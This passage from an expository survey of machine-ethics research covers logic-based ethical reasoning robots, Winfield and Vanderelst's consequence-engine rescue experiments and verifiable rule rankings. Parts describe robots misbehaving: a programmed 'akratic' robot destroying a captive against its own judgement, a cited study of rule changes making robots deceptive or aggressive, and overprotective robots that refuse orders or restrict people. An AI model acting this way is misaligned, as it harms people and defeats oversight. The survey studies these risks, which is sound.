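| Push | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s |

Testing F1 and F3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases combined, bringing the total to just over four seconds, or about two per dilemma. This was for a world of two tracks, one trolley and three people. A kitchen would need many more formulae, and the tea robot had six seconds to reach the woman at the stove.

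The verdicts agree with those of most people. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which many participants followed the doctrine, whatever their background. They also cite a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which found that people judge a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human. A robot that copies the usual verdicts about humans may therefore not do what people expect of robots.

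The push case also shows how limited the program's model of intention is. Most people would say that someone who pushes P3 in front of a trolley to stop it intends at least for the trolley to hit P3. The program doesn't derive that intention because it has no rule that an agent who intends an end also intends the means. Without F4, it would have approved the push.

A later version of the doctrine allows self-sacrifice. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe an exception to F4 for harm that the agent knows will fall only on itself, so a robot could throw itself in front of the trolley. To use this exception, the robot needs beliefs about itself as itself. A demonstration by Bringsjord's RAIR Lab involves such a belief. Three robots learn that two of them have received a pill that makes them unable to speak and the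 third has received a placebo. Asked which pill it got, one robot says "I don't know", notices that it has just spoken, and concludes that it got the placebo.

### A quick check before slow reasoning

No robot could spend two seconds on a proof before every movement. In the design that Bringsjord's group developed with Matthias Scheutz's robotics laboratory at Tufts University, most decisions get only a quick check. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes four layers of increasing power:

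1. Fast, shallow processing, modelled on the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, looks for signs that a situation raises an ethical question.
2. If it does, the next layer looks for a similar case from the past and considers making the same decision.
3. If that gives no confident answer, the robot reasons in DCEC.
4. The top layer adds a logic for statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

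The answer then goes back to the control system that Scheutz's laboratory supplies.

Bringsjord justified the deeper layers on the grounds that war is unpredictable. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), he argued that "no finite ruleset created ahead of time by humans can anticipate every possible scenario". The announcement describes a robot medic carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital when it meets a marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to stop. If it stops, it finds that the marine may bleed to death without traction, which will be extremely painful. The doctrine of double effect handles the pain well, because traction would stop the bleeding even if it did not hurt. The doctrine helps less with the decision to stop, which depends on how urgently the hospital needs the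 medicine.

The design saves time, but it depends on the quick check in the bottom layer. If that check misses the ethical question, the robot never starts the reasoning that would have answered it. In the kitchen, most of the problem is recognising that a woman walking across the room is a moral matter, and the bottom layer would have to do that.

The proofs can also cover good acts that go beyond duty. Bringsjord came to think that "forbidden", "neutral" and "obligatory" were too few categories, and added others, including "civil" and "heroic" for these acts. In one demonstration, a Nao robot has to decide whether to dive to save a character called Bert. Its premises are that the payoff from diving is above a threshold, that the payoff from not diving is below it, and that it has no duty to dive. The program proves from these premises that the dive goes beyond duty, that the robot intends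 it, and that it happens. A logicist robot can therefore start a rescue, which a system that can only veto actions cannot do, although in this case someone had worked out the payoffs beforehand.

### The robot that took revenge

A robot can have a correct proof and still not act on it. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, studied this problem as akrasia, the philosophers' term for acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. Their definition has eight conditions. In short, the agent believes it ought to do one thing, desires to do another, and knows it cannot do both. The desire overrides the belief, so the agent does the forbidden thing, and afterwards it believes it should have done its duty.

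Most of these conditions translate directly into DCEC. The "because" is expressed indirectly, by requiring that the forbidden action be provable from the robot's knowledge base when the desire is in it, and no longer provable when the desire is removed. Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that they could not capture the surge of feeling a person has when giving in to temptation.

They staged the problem with a Nao robot called Robert, whose job was to detain small wheeled enemies known as sparkbots without harming them. In the story, sparkbots had once knocked Robert over and injured him, which left him with a desire to destroy them that could range in strength from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). In the first scene, Robert catches a sparkbot and proves to himself that he ought not to destroy it, but destroys it anyway. In the second, the layered ethical system controls him through his operating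 system, and he leaves the captured sparkbot alone.

The researchers programmed the desire, so the scenes are not evidence that robots are prone to revenge. Their explanation of how such behaviour might arise is more useful, because it could apply to any robot that receives software updates, whether or not it has anything like a desire. In their explanation, Robert's self-defence module caused no trouble until his owners added the detainee module, which conflicts with it.

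### Speed and proofs that may never end

First-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may go on forever if there is none. DCEC has this problem because it contains all of first-order logic, unlike the logic in the hospital example.

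If a robot must prove that an action is permissible before taking it, a slow proof search only delays the action. That delay is acceptable before firing a weapon but not in a rescue. Slow search is more dangerous when a clause depends on the absence of a proof, as F3b and the weaker form of F1 do, because a robot with a deadline has to treat "no proof yet" as "no proof". If the robot needs ten seconds to derive a prohibition but must decide in six, the prohibition has no effect.

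In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues replied to the worry about speed by estimating that a code and its background would come to no more than four million formulae, which computers could already handle fast enough. They also noted that theorem provers were improving steadily. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added that a library of common proof patterns would help, and that software verification and formalised physics cope with the same difficulty. But engineers in those fields can leave a prover running overnight, so the comparison works best for checks made in advance, such as an ethical operating system examining a new module before installing it.

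The guarantee also has a gap. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had still not shown that their proof algorithm is sound (it proves only what follows) and complete (it finds every proof there is), and they listed this as future work. They should have shown soundness first, because the method's main selling point is certainty. They also had not compared the algorithm's speed with that of other provers, because no similar system for DCEC existed.

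### Uncertain premises

Proofs have no natural way to express that something is probably true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that their version of double effect could not handle uncertainty. The rules of DCEC make this worse, because whatever an agent perceives it also knows, and whatever it knows is true. A robot that mistakes a wedding party for soldiers must either conclude that they are soldiers or doubt whether it perceived anything. Arkin's governor at least allows for a doubtful sighting, because it uses a simple threshold for certainty.

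*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives beliefs five levels of strength, based on work by Chisholm: acceptable, some presumption in favour, beyond reasonable doubt, evident, and certain. It uses words because ordinary people find raw probabilities hard to understand. A conclusion is as strong as the weakest belief behind it, and the system does not combine beliefs whose strengths are too far apart.

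The idea is attractive for explaining decisions, but it still treats beliefs that come straight from perception as certain, and the weakest-belief rule doesn't account for how small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent beliefs, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described the system as work in progress.

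In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) studied a related case in which an artificial agent has to solve an ethical problem using reports from other agents that may contradict each other. This is a better model of a real robot, which might receive a door sensor's report that the kitchen is empty while its camera shows somebody at the stove.

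### Reading a machine's intentions

Whether an action complies with the doctrine of double effect depends on what the agent intends, which the action's effects do not reveal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one does so only to spare the person, while the other has learned to like killing dogs. Only the first car complies with the doctrine.

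They also reject inferring a machine's intentions from what it values. Most people would greatly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is.

A program can therefore check a machine against the doctrine only if the machine gives access to its intentions and to what its code prohibits. A classical planner meets the first requirement easily, because its goal is written down. A machine that shows only its inputs and outputs cannot be checked. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered having such a machine report its intentions in words, but that would mean trusting its reports. This restriction matters more now than in 2017, because robots rely more on trained networks, which do not store their goals as formulae. F3b makes the problem worse, since a robot passes whenever the program finds no proof of a bad intention, and so a machine whose intentions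 nobody can read would always pass.

Leaving out F5 also removes the only requirement that the harm be unavoidable. Suppose the trolley has an emergency brake that would save all three people. Diverting the trolley towards P3 would still pass F1 to F4, because the program compares diverting it with doing nothing, not with braking. Unless the code separately requires the least harmful option, the robot may kill P3 unnecessarily. Govindarajulu and colleagues later wrote that a reasoner should be able to find the most ethical action, as well as prove that an action is ethical. Finding the most ethical action would largely solve this problem.

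### The frame problem and the soda-can towers

Even a perfect ethical reasoner needs the right description of the scene. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs, then at Tufts, showed how much this involves even when the rule is simple. In his example, a robot stands in a room with several towers of soda cans and must not knock down any tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is absent.

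When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then turns it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives into the cans because it has no rule that driving forward into a tower knocks the tower over. A programmer can add this rule, but then needs others for a tower hidden behind another one, or a tower that falls against its neighbour. Each new ability, such as throwing things, multiplies the cases the rules must cover. But a robot with all the necessary rules may spend so long working out possible consequences that it never acts.

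This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's many consequences matter without going through them all. The original, narrower problem was how to describe everything an action leaves unchanged. The event calculus deals with this narrower problem, and the trolley simulations include formulae for it. But the programmers had already decided what was relevant in the simulated world.

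People can also mislead the robot. Briggs's next robot believes everything it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. An improved version trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. A third version stops believing anyone who gives it an unethical order. It cannot be tricked this way, but it becomes useless to honest people who have merely confused two towers, because it no longer believes their explanations.

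Briggs concluded that the robot has to work out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and still wants it done. The robot could ask, for example by pointing out that going straight ahead will knock down the red tower, and an honest operator would then apologise. DCEC is better suited to recording such facts about knowledge and desire than the governor's list of true and false statements, but the robot still has to find out by other means which of them are true.

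The same dependence affects a more ambitious use of the method. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) describes two simple simulations. In one, an AI system blocks a person's action after proving in DCEC that the action is forbidden. The proof uses a principle of the form "if Φ, this person ought not to do α", so its conclusion depends on the system being right about Φ. If the system is wrong, it stops someone who has done nothing wrong, even though the proof is valid.

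*Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) proposes that logical agents check themselves while they run, to prevent unwanted behaviour that designers could not fully predict. The checks would also let a robot refuse a built-in action that would violate a rule it has since learned for its current situation, although a faulty rule could make it refuse wrongly.

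## Simulating consequences before acting

Briggs's soda-can robot needed a separate rule for each way a tower could fall. A robot with a physics simulator could do without such rules. It could simulate driving forward, find that the cans would fall, and stay where it is. Alan Winfield, Dieter Vanderelst and their colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that choose their actions this way.

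Until 2014, Winfield thought ethical robots were impossible. He changed his mind after considering what people do when they see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Most would intervene, which requires both kindness and the ability to predict where the other person is going. Roboticists already had software for making such predictions: the simulators they use to test control programs before loading them onto a real robot.

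### Thinking as simulated action

Vanderelst and Winfield drew on the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that thinking uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving. In Germund Hesslow's version, someone who imagines reaching for a hot pan starts the action in the brain without moving. By association, the brain then produces something like the heat the person would feel, which prompts the next imagined action, such as pulling the hand back. If the theory is right, people do not think mainly by manipulating abstract symbols the way a theorem prover does.

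Vanderelst and Winfield followed the theory only loosely. They acknowledged that cognitive scientists have not worked out how mental simulation is computed, so they based their simulator on what a robot would need. They suggested that robots could also simulate people's emotions, but their own robot predicts little more than where it and the person will end up.

A related theory about understanding other minds holds that people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the others' place. A rival theory holds that they apply learned or innate rules about how people behave. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, classified his ethical robots as a mixture of the two. They simulate themselves with a copy of their own controller, but they predict what a person will do by applying a simple rule, that people keep moving in a straight line, rather than by putting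 themselves in the person's place.

The consequence engine turns the idea into a loop:

1. The robot's controller lists possible next actions.
2. The engine sets its simulator to match the current positions of the robot, the person and any hazards.
3. It simulates each action with a model of the robot, a model of the person and a model of the world.
4. An evaluator scores the predicted outcome for the robot and for the person.
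5. A rule combines the scores and picks an action, which can override what the controller was going to do. The loop then starts again from the new positions.

The engine runs alongside the controller, so the robot still works if someone switches the engine off, though without foresight.

A robot could also predict outcomes with less computing power by using stored associations, such as a table recording that deliveries to room 221 disturb a patient. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of their article, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) preferred simulation because it can predict outcomes correctly in situations the robot has never met, so designers don't have to list every hazard in advance.

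Bongard, Zykov and Lipson had already built a four-legged robot that used a model of its own body to recover from damage, and Vaughan and Zuluaga had shown that a robot could avoid unsafe actions by simulating itself and its surroundings. Winfield's group had to add a person to the simulation, and a rule about what should happen to that person, to make such a robot ethical in even a minimal sense.

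### The robot, the human and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, start with a robot and a human who are both near a hole in the ground. The human is walking towards it. The robot has four possible actions, and the evaluator rates the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
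| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here that action is "ahead right", which causes a slow collision that keeps the human out of the hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield remark in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) that bumping into someone is against the rules but avoids a greater harm.

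In 2025 Winfield described the winning action as the one with the lowest combined value. In this table that rule gives the same result, since "ahead right" totals 8 and the others total 10 or 20. But the results would differ if a collision were rated 6 for each party. The total would be 12, and a robot that added the numbers would let the human fall. Under the 2014 rule, the robot would still choose the collision, because its own safety counts only when the human's is not at stake.

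Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square with 60-centimetre sides. One e-puck was the ethical robot, and another was the proxy human, which could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole.

The consequence engine ran every half second. Its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half second, enough to look ten seconds ahead for 30 actions. Each action was to drive to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. In ten seconds the ethical robot could cover at most 1 metre and the proxy human 0.7 metres. The engine ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi, because the simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck had.

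In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone and its goal lay beyond the hole. It avoided the hole in every run. In the second, the proxy human drove straight at the hole. The ethical robot set off towards its own goal, but when the engine predicted that the proxy human would fall in, it turned aside and moved into the proxy human's path. The proxy human's collision avoidance then steered it away from the hole, and the ethical robot continued to its goal. The intervention kept the proxy human out of the hole in every run.

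These rescues depended partly on the simulation, which the engine used to detect danger, and partly on a tendency the designers had programmed into the robot to approach whoever was in danger. To score 30 actions, Winfield and colleagues replaced the small table with mathematical functions that act like forces. One pulls the robot towards its goal. A stronger one pulls it towards another robot, but only when the engine predicts danger for that robot. The team added this second pull to speed up the robot's reactions and wrote that it was not strictly necessary.

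### Two proxy humans and a robot that dithers

The first two trials worked so well that the researchers made the test harder by adding a second proxy human. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and headed for it. The researchers gave the ethical robot no rule for choosing between them because they believed ethicists, not engineers, should decide on one.

Winfield reports 33 runs. The robot saved one of the two proxy humans in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

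In many of the failed runs, the robot clearly had enough time to save one of the proxy humans. In the videos, it started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. It happens because the engine makes a new choice every half second and keeps no record of the last one. When the two rescues have nearly equal scores, a small change in position is enough to reverse their ranking. If the robot drives the wrong way for half a second and then has to return, it loses a second, and each proxy human gets about 7 centimetres closer to the hole.

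The successes were partly luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger slightly before the other. After it rescued the first proxy human, the robot faced a situation like the second trial, and occasionally it had time to rescue the other.

Running the engine less often would reduce the dithering, but the robot might then head steadily for the wrong place. The engine simulates the proxy human moving in a perfectly straight line, which the real one does not do, so each prediction is slightly wrong. The error shrinks as the ethical robot gets closer and the engine keeps restarting from measured positions.

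Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, blame the robot's dithering on its lack of a lasting memory. They considered making the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but thought this would be "just as bad". It would presumably keep chasing the first person even after that person had turned back and only the second was still in danger. As a compromise, the robot could keep its current target unless another became better by a set amount or the current rescue became impossible. It would then need to remember only its current target, but someone would still have to choose the amount.

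### Asimov's laws on two humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield moved the method to two Nao humanoids, one as the ethical robot and the other as the proxy human. Their arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B. The experimenters could designate either table as dangerous. The proxy human could walk at about 3 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at about 8, fast enough to catch up. The ethical layer ran about once per second.

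The ethical robot inferred the proxy human's destination from the direction of its head, which always faced the table it was walking to. It considered up to five places to go: the two tables and three points along the proxy human's predicted path. It dropped any place it could not reach first. For the remaining options, it extended both robots' paths in straight lines and assumed that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. A rescue was possible because the designers had included the points along the path among the options.

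In four experiments, with the same code throughout, they tested the order of priority in Asimov's laws:

- **Self-preservation.** The ethical robot starts towards a dangerous table, and nobody else is at risk. The ethical layer sends it to the safe one.
- **Obedience.** The proxy human stands still and orders it to go to the dangerous table. It goes.
- **Human safety.** The proxy human walks towards the dangerous table. The ethical robot blocks its path and, once the proxy human has stopped, continues to its own goal.
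- **Human safety against obedience.** The same happens, but the proxy human has ordered the ethical robot to go to the other table. It blocks the path first and then carries out the order.

In a variant of the last experiment, the proxy human headed for a safe destination but ordered the robot to go to a dangerous one. The robot went straight to the dangerous destination, so it did not disobey unless it had to. The published plots show five trials of each main experiment, which is enough to demonstrate that the mechanism works in these scenes but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

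### Calculating the scores

The robot converts the distance d, in metres, between someone's predicted final position and the dangerous table into a safety level:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the slope of 10 and the midpoint of 0.25 arbitrarily and reported that other values gave similar results.

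The desirability D of an option depends on whether the person ends up safe, which means a safety level above 0.75, or a distance of more than about 36 centimetres:

D = I_robot + 0.75 × O, if I_person > 0.75

D = I_person, if I_person ≤ 0.75

Here O is 1 if the robot follows an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. Suppose that everyone who stays out of danger ends up at least a metre from the dangerous table, except where the table below states otherwise. The options in the two experiments with orders then score as follows:

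| Option | I_person | O | I_robot | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obedience** | | | | |
| Go to the dangerous table, as ordered | 1.00 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Go to the safe table | 1.00 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| **Human safety against obedience** | | | | |
| Go to the safe table, as ordered | 0.08 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Block the path, 1 m from the danger | 1.00 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Go to the dangerous table, so that the person stops 0.5 m short | 0.92 | −1 | 0.08 | −0.67 |

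In the first case, obeying wins by a clear margin of 0.58. In the second, blocking the path wins by only 0.17. That margin could not be much larger, because an option that disregards an order but keeps the person out of danger cannot score above 0.25.

According to the 2017 article, the ethical layer enforces the best option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2. Taken literally, this rule would have let the proxy human walk into danger. It would often have prevented the rescue when no order was given, too, because two good places to block the path score almost the same. In the 2016 version, the margin is instead the difference between the best and worst options, which here is 0.92. The robot did carry out the rescues, so it probably used the 2016 definition, which would make the 2017 description wrong. The code that Vanderelst and Winfield published with the 2017 article should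 show which definition the robot used.

Unlike Asimov's laws, the formula also does not always put human safety first. Suppose the robot has an order to be elsewhere and can block the person's path only by standing 30 centimetres from the danger. Its own safety level would be 0.62, so the rescue would score 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13. Following the order and letting the person walk into danger would score 0.08, so the robot would follow the order. The same happens whenever such a rescue brings the robot within about 40 centimetres of the danger. The four experiments would reveal this only if the robot had to get that close.

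The scoring rule in the 2016 version avoids this fault by ignoring the robot's own safety whenever the person has given an order or is in danger. Obedience then needs no score, because an order replaces the robot's goal, and the ethical layer does not change that goal if every option is equally safe for the person.

### Two people again

When two proxy humans walked toward different dangerous tables, one faster than the other, the Nao saved the slower one, who was further from danger. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this. They expected a reasonable rescuer to stop the person closest to danger first and then try to stop the other.

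The robot added the safety levels of the two proxy humans and chose the single action with the highest total. It never simulated a sequence of actions, such as stopping the fast proxy human and then going back for the slow one, so it could not find a sequence that might save both. When the experimenters set the two speeds equal, random variation still made one proxy human slightly slower, and the robot tried to save that one.

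The Nao also dithered. Winfield reports that in three of five trials it moved towards one proxy human and then switched to the other, which he called "pathologically indecisive". The 0.2 margin was meant to prevent needless switching. But if the robot measures the margin between the best and worst options, the margin cannot prevent switching between two rescues that are almost equally good and both far better than the worst option.

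### What the simulation leaves out

In both sets of experiments, overhead cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots, and the researchers told the ethical robot where the danger was, so it did not have to find the people or the dangers itself. Because the e-puck's model of the world was fixed in advance, the robot could not have responded if someone had moved the hole.

The proxy humans were also easier to predict and save than real people. They moved in nearly straight lines, had no information about the danger, and stopped or turned away when the ethical robot came close. A person in a hurry might step around the robot. Someone who stopped might start walking again once the robot left, and the Nao would leave because it evaluates blocking a path only while the person is moving.

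A robot with perfect knowledge of the present still can't be sure where someone is going. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, adapted the ethical layer to a simulated 15-by-15 grid with lava in some squares. The robot did not know the human's destination, so it judged the danger from the direction the human was facing and the number of squares to the nearest lava. When they gave the human a safe route that passed close to the lava, the robot still tried to stop the human. They also pointed out that a human could zigzag into the lava without ever facing it.

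A larger warning distance produces more false alarms, and a smaller one leaves the robot less time to act. Alvarez and colleagues treated this as an ethical choice as well as a technical one, since every false alarm restricts someone's freedom. Asimov's Second Law would not help, because a robot that predicted harm to the person would ignore an order to stop interfering. A robot designed only to protect its owner's physical safety might do so best by never letting them leave the house.

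Winfield's group tried one way of giving people more say. In some experiments, the ethical robot called out "danger!" If the proxy human replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. This would suit an adult who knows the stove is hot and wants to turn it off, but it would be less suitable for someone with dementia, who might give the same reply and forget the warning a moment later.

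Predictions can also fail because the other party is making predictions too. In what Winfield calls the pedestrian experiment, two robots approached each other, each with a consequence engine that modelled the other as going straight on. They passed without trouble in four of five runs, but in the fifth both turned into each other's path at the same moment and did a brief "dance", like two people in a corridor, before getting past. People around a care robot will also try to anticipate its movements, so a model in which they ignore the robot until it blocks them will sometimes be wrong.

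### Later uses of the consequence engine

The engine's clearest benefit so far has been in ordinary safety. Blum, Winfield and Hafner had a robot travel down a corridor where five others moved at random, and compared the consequence engine with purely reactive control. With the engine, the robot travelled slightly further, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety distance fell to zero. The rescue trials had no such comparison, so this experiment is better evidence that simulation improves a robot's behaviour.

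*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes another use of simulation, the imitation of goals. A robot watches another robot take a detour and simulates the routes that were available. If the direct route was blocked, the observer ignores the detour and goes straight to the goal. If the direct route was open, it infers that the detour had a purpose and copies it. An ethical robot could infer where a person is going in a similar way, rather than from the direction of their gaze alone.

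Winfield also proposed that robots could turn their simulations into explanations. The engine normally discards the actions it rejects, but a robot that kept them could answer "Why did you just do that?" by describing what it had predicted. It could answer "What would you do if I fell down?" by simulating the fall. In 2018 this was still a thought experiment. The Nao's ethical layer did not produce explanations either, although the 2016 design included a module for them. When Winfield presented the approach in 2025, he still described only the e-puck and Nao experiments.

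### Does simulation replace logic?

Vanderelst and Winfield presented simulation as an alternative to the logic-based methods that dominated machine ethics, but concluded more cautiously that it was an additional method. The second description is more accurate, because simulation replaces only part of what a logical system does. It can predict whether a tower of soda cans will fall, but it does not help the robot decide whether the fall matters, or whether the owner's wishes outweigh the operator's.

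In the Nao, Vanderelst and Winfield built those decisions into the formula for D, which sets how much an order counts, how close to danger is too close, and when the robot should risk itself. The formula is a set of rules written as arithmetic. The simulator would work just as well with different rules, and *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), by the same two researchers, showed how easily a changed rule makes the robot deceptive or aggressive.

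A score based only on outcomes also misses distinctions that are essential to some moral theories. A consequence engine that counted deaths would give the same score to diverting the trolley and to pushing someone in front of it, although the doctrine of double effect distinguishes between them. To tell them apart, the robot would need to record how each death came about and what the robot itself intended. In an assessment published by Robohub, a commentator quoted by Winfield claims only that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, not that it can choose the right action overall.

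Simulation and logical reasoning can work together. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program simulated the trolley before testing the clauses of the doctrine of double effect, but it used logical formulae written for that one scene. A physics simulator could predict outcomes in many more scenes, and a logical system could then judge those outcomes. Bremner and colleagues moved toward this by keeping the simulation but replacing the numerical score with explicit rules.

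## Ranking predicted outcomes and verifying the ranking

Vanderelst and Winfield's Nao robot combined a person's safety, its own obedience and its own safety in one score. A single score is fast to calculate and easy to tune, but Bremner and colleagues abandoned it in 2019, partly because people find it hard to follow. Nobody can work out from a total of 0.25 why the robot disobeyed an order. They also wanted to use model checking, in which a program automatically explores every state another program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. Model checking needs a finite number of states, and a score can take infinitely many values. Their robot therefore ranks its options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing them on the second consideration only if they tie on the first.

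### A fixed order of comparison

The robot compares two options in this order:

1. How far from danger would the human end up?
2. If the human has given an order, how close would the robot get to where the human sent it?
3. How far from danger would the robot end up?
4. If the human is still far from danger, which option gives the robot more time to wait at the meeting point? If the human is already close, which option needs less walking?

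The last step breaks ties in favour of shorter waits, which leave less room for errors in the predicted timing, and shorter walks, which give the robot fewer chances to fall over.

Each of the first three steps has a threshold, beyond which any result is good enough and counts as a tie. Bremner and colleagues' comparison symbol means "better" in some of their definitions and "worse" in another, so let x ≻ y always mean that x is better than y. For a distance from danger, v, with threshold T:

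x ≻ y if v(x) > T > v(y), or if T > v(x) > v(y)

If both distances are above T, the options tie. For step 2, where a smaller distance is better, the inequalities are reversed.

In one of the team's trials, a proxy human walked towards a dangerous object, A, while the robot's own goal was a safe object, B. The robot had five options: A, B, and three points on the proxy human's path, i1, i2 and i3. Both danger thresholds were 1.5 metres. The distances below are made up, but they lead to the choice the real robot made:

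| Option | Human's distance from A | Robot's distance from A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | Loses at step 1 |
| B | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | Loses at step 1 |
| i1 | 1.9 m | 1.4 m | Chosen |
| i2 | 1.6 m | 1.1 m | Loses at step 3 |
| i3 | 1.3 m | 0.8 m | Loses at step 1 |

Only i1 and i2 keep the human more than 1.5 metres from A, so they tie at step 1 and beat the rest. Nobody has given an order, so the robot skips step 2. At step 3, both points are too close to A for the robot's safety, and i1 wins because it is further away. If the human had ordered the robot to go to A, i2 would have won at step 2 because it is nearer to A, although stopping at either point would not carry out the order.

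With the fixed order, the robot no longer puts its own safety before a person's, as the old formula sometimes did. But below the threshold, any difference in the person's distance from danger decides the ranking, so the robot would disobey a command or risk its own destruction to keep someone 51 centimetres from danger instead of 50. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* had already pointed out that a strict order of priority can't make an exception for outcomes that are very bad for the robot and only slightly bad for a person.

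Setting the thresholds is also an ethical choice. Raising the threshold for danger to the robot makes the robot more protective of itself, but only among options that tie on human safety and obedience. Bremner and colleagues consider this acceptable because each threshold has a label and a plain meaning, so people can inspect it.

### Interception points, rules and the ethical black box

The robot's controller proposes only A and B. If the human would end up too close to danger in both simulations, the ethical layer calls its planner module. The planner finds the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, then adds two more points at equal intervals further along. These three points are enough to give the robot a choice without slowing it down.

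This procedure works for people walking in straight lines towards a hazard, but it would not help if the right response were to switch off a stove or call a nurse. Bremner and colleagues admitted that it does not generalise well and suggested using machine learning to search for promising plans. That search would need an overall score to guide it, which would bring back part of what they had removed.

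They wrote the ranking as a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by explicit rules over its beliefs, desires and intentions. They built a library called BDIPython for the common language Python, because few roboticists know the specialised languages for such programs. Each rule has a condition, called a guard, and a body that runs when the guard is true. Under one rule, if the human is close to danger and option x beats every other option, with walking distance as the tie-breaker, the agent adds the belief that x is the current task. The level of the controller that produces movements looks up this belief and carries out the task. A second rule covers a human who is still far from danger, and another calls the planner. The robot had no goals, so it did not use the "desires" part of the design.

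The layer also contains an ethical black box, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed by analogy with an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores time-stamped records of positions, the options with their predicted results, the robot's beliefs, the rules that ran and the outcome of each comparison. An investigator could use this log to establish that the robot stepped in front of somebody because it inferred that they were heading for A, and then check whether that inference was correct. Bremner and colleagues argued that outsiders need access to these records, even if manufacturers fear liability. At the time, car companies let only their own experts see the data from partly self-driving vehicles.

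### Five trials with a Nao

The team again used two Naos, and the proxy human walked at about half the ethical robot's speed. They report one trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several:

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The human stands still, and the robot's own goal is A | Went to B |
| Obedience | The human stands still and orders it to A | Went to A |
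| Save human | The human walks to A, and the robot's own goal is B | Blocked the path, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | The human walks to A and has ordered the robot to A | Blocked the path, then went to A |
| Save human, with tie-breakers | As in "Save human" | Waited on the path nearer to A, then went to B |

The first four experiments largely repeat Vanderelst and Winfield's and show that the new rules reproduce the old behaviour. In the third, the robot misjudged the travel times and met the proxy human from the side instead of on its path. The rescue still worked because the robot kept choosing again as the positions changed.

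In the fifth trial, the robot met the proxy human on the path. The researchers had lowered both danger thresholds to 1 metre so that the tie-breakers would apply in their small arena. Points i1 and i2 were then both safe enough for everyone, and the robot chose i2 because it could wait there longer. This made the meeting more reliable but let the proxy human come closer to the hazard. The experiment cannot show whether this trade-off is a good one, because the researchers made two changes at once and published only one trial with these settings.

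None of the trials had two people in danger. The ranking has no rule for that case, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that Asimov's laws have none either.

### Checking every choice

Even many successful trials leave most situations untested. For model checking, a translator turned the BDI rules into a Java data structure, which a program called AJPF then explored. AJPF gave the agent information, let it choose, tested the choice, and went back to try the next combination. In each comparison of two options, it only had to consider whether the first was better, the second was better, or they tied, without using distances. Three considerations with three results each give 27 combinations, before counting the tie-breakers.

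The team checked one property for each of Asimov's laws, with the human's order in force:

- **First Law.** The robot never chooses an option if another would be better for the human's safety.
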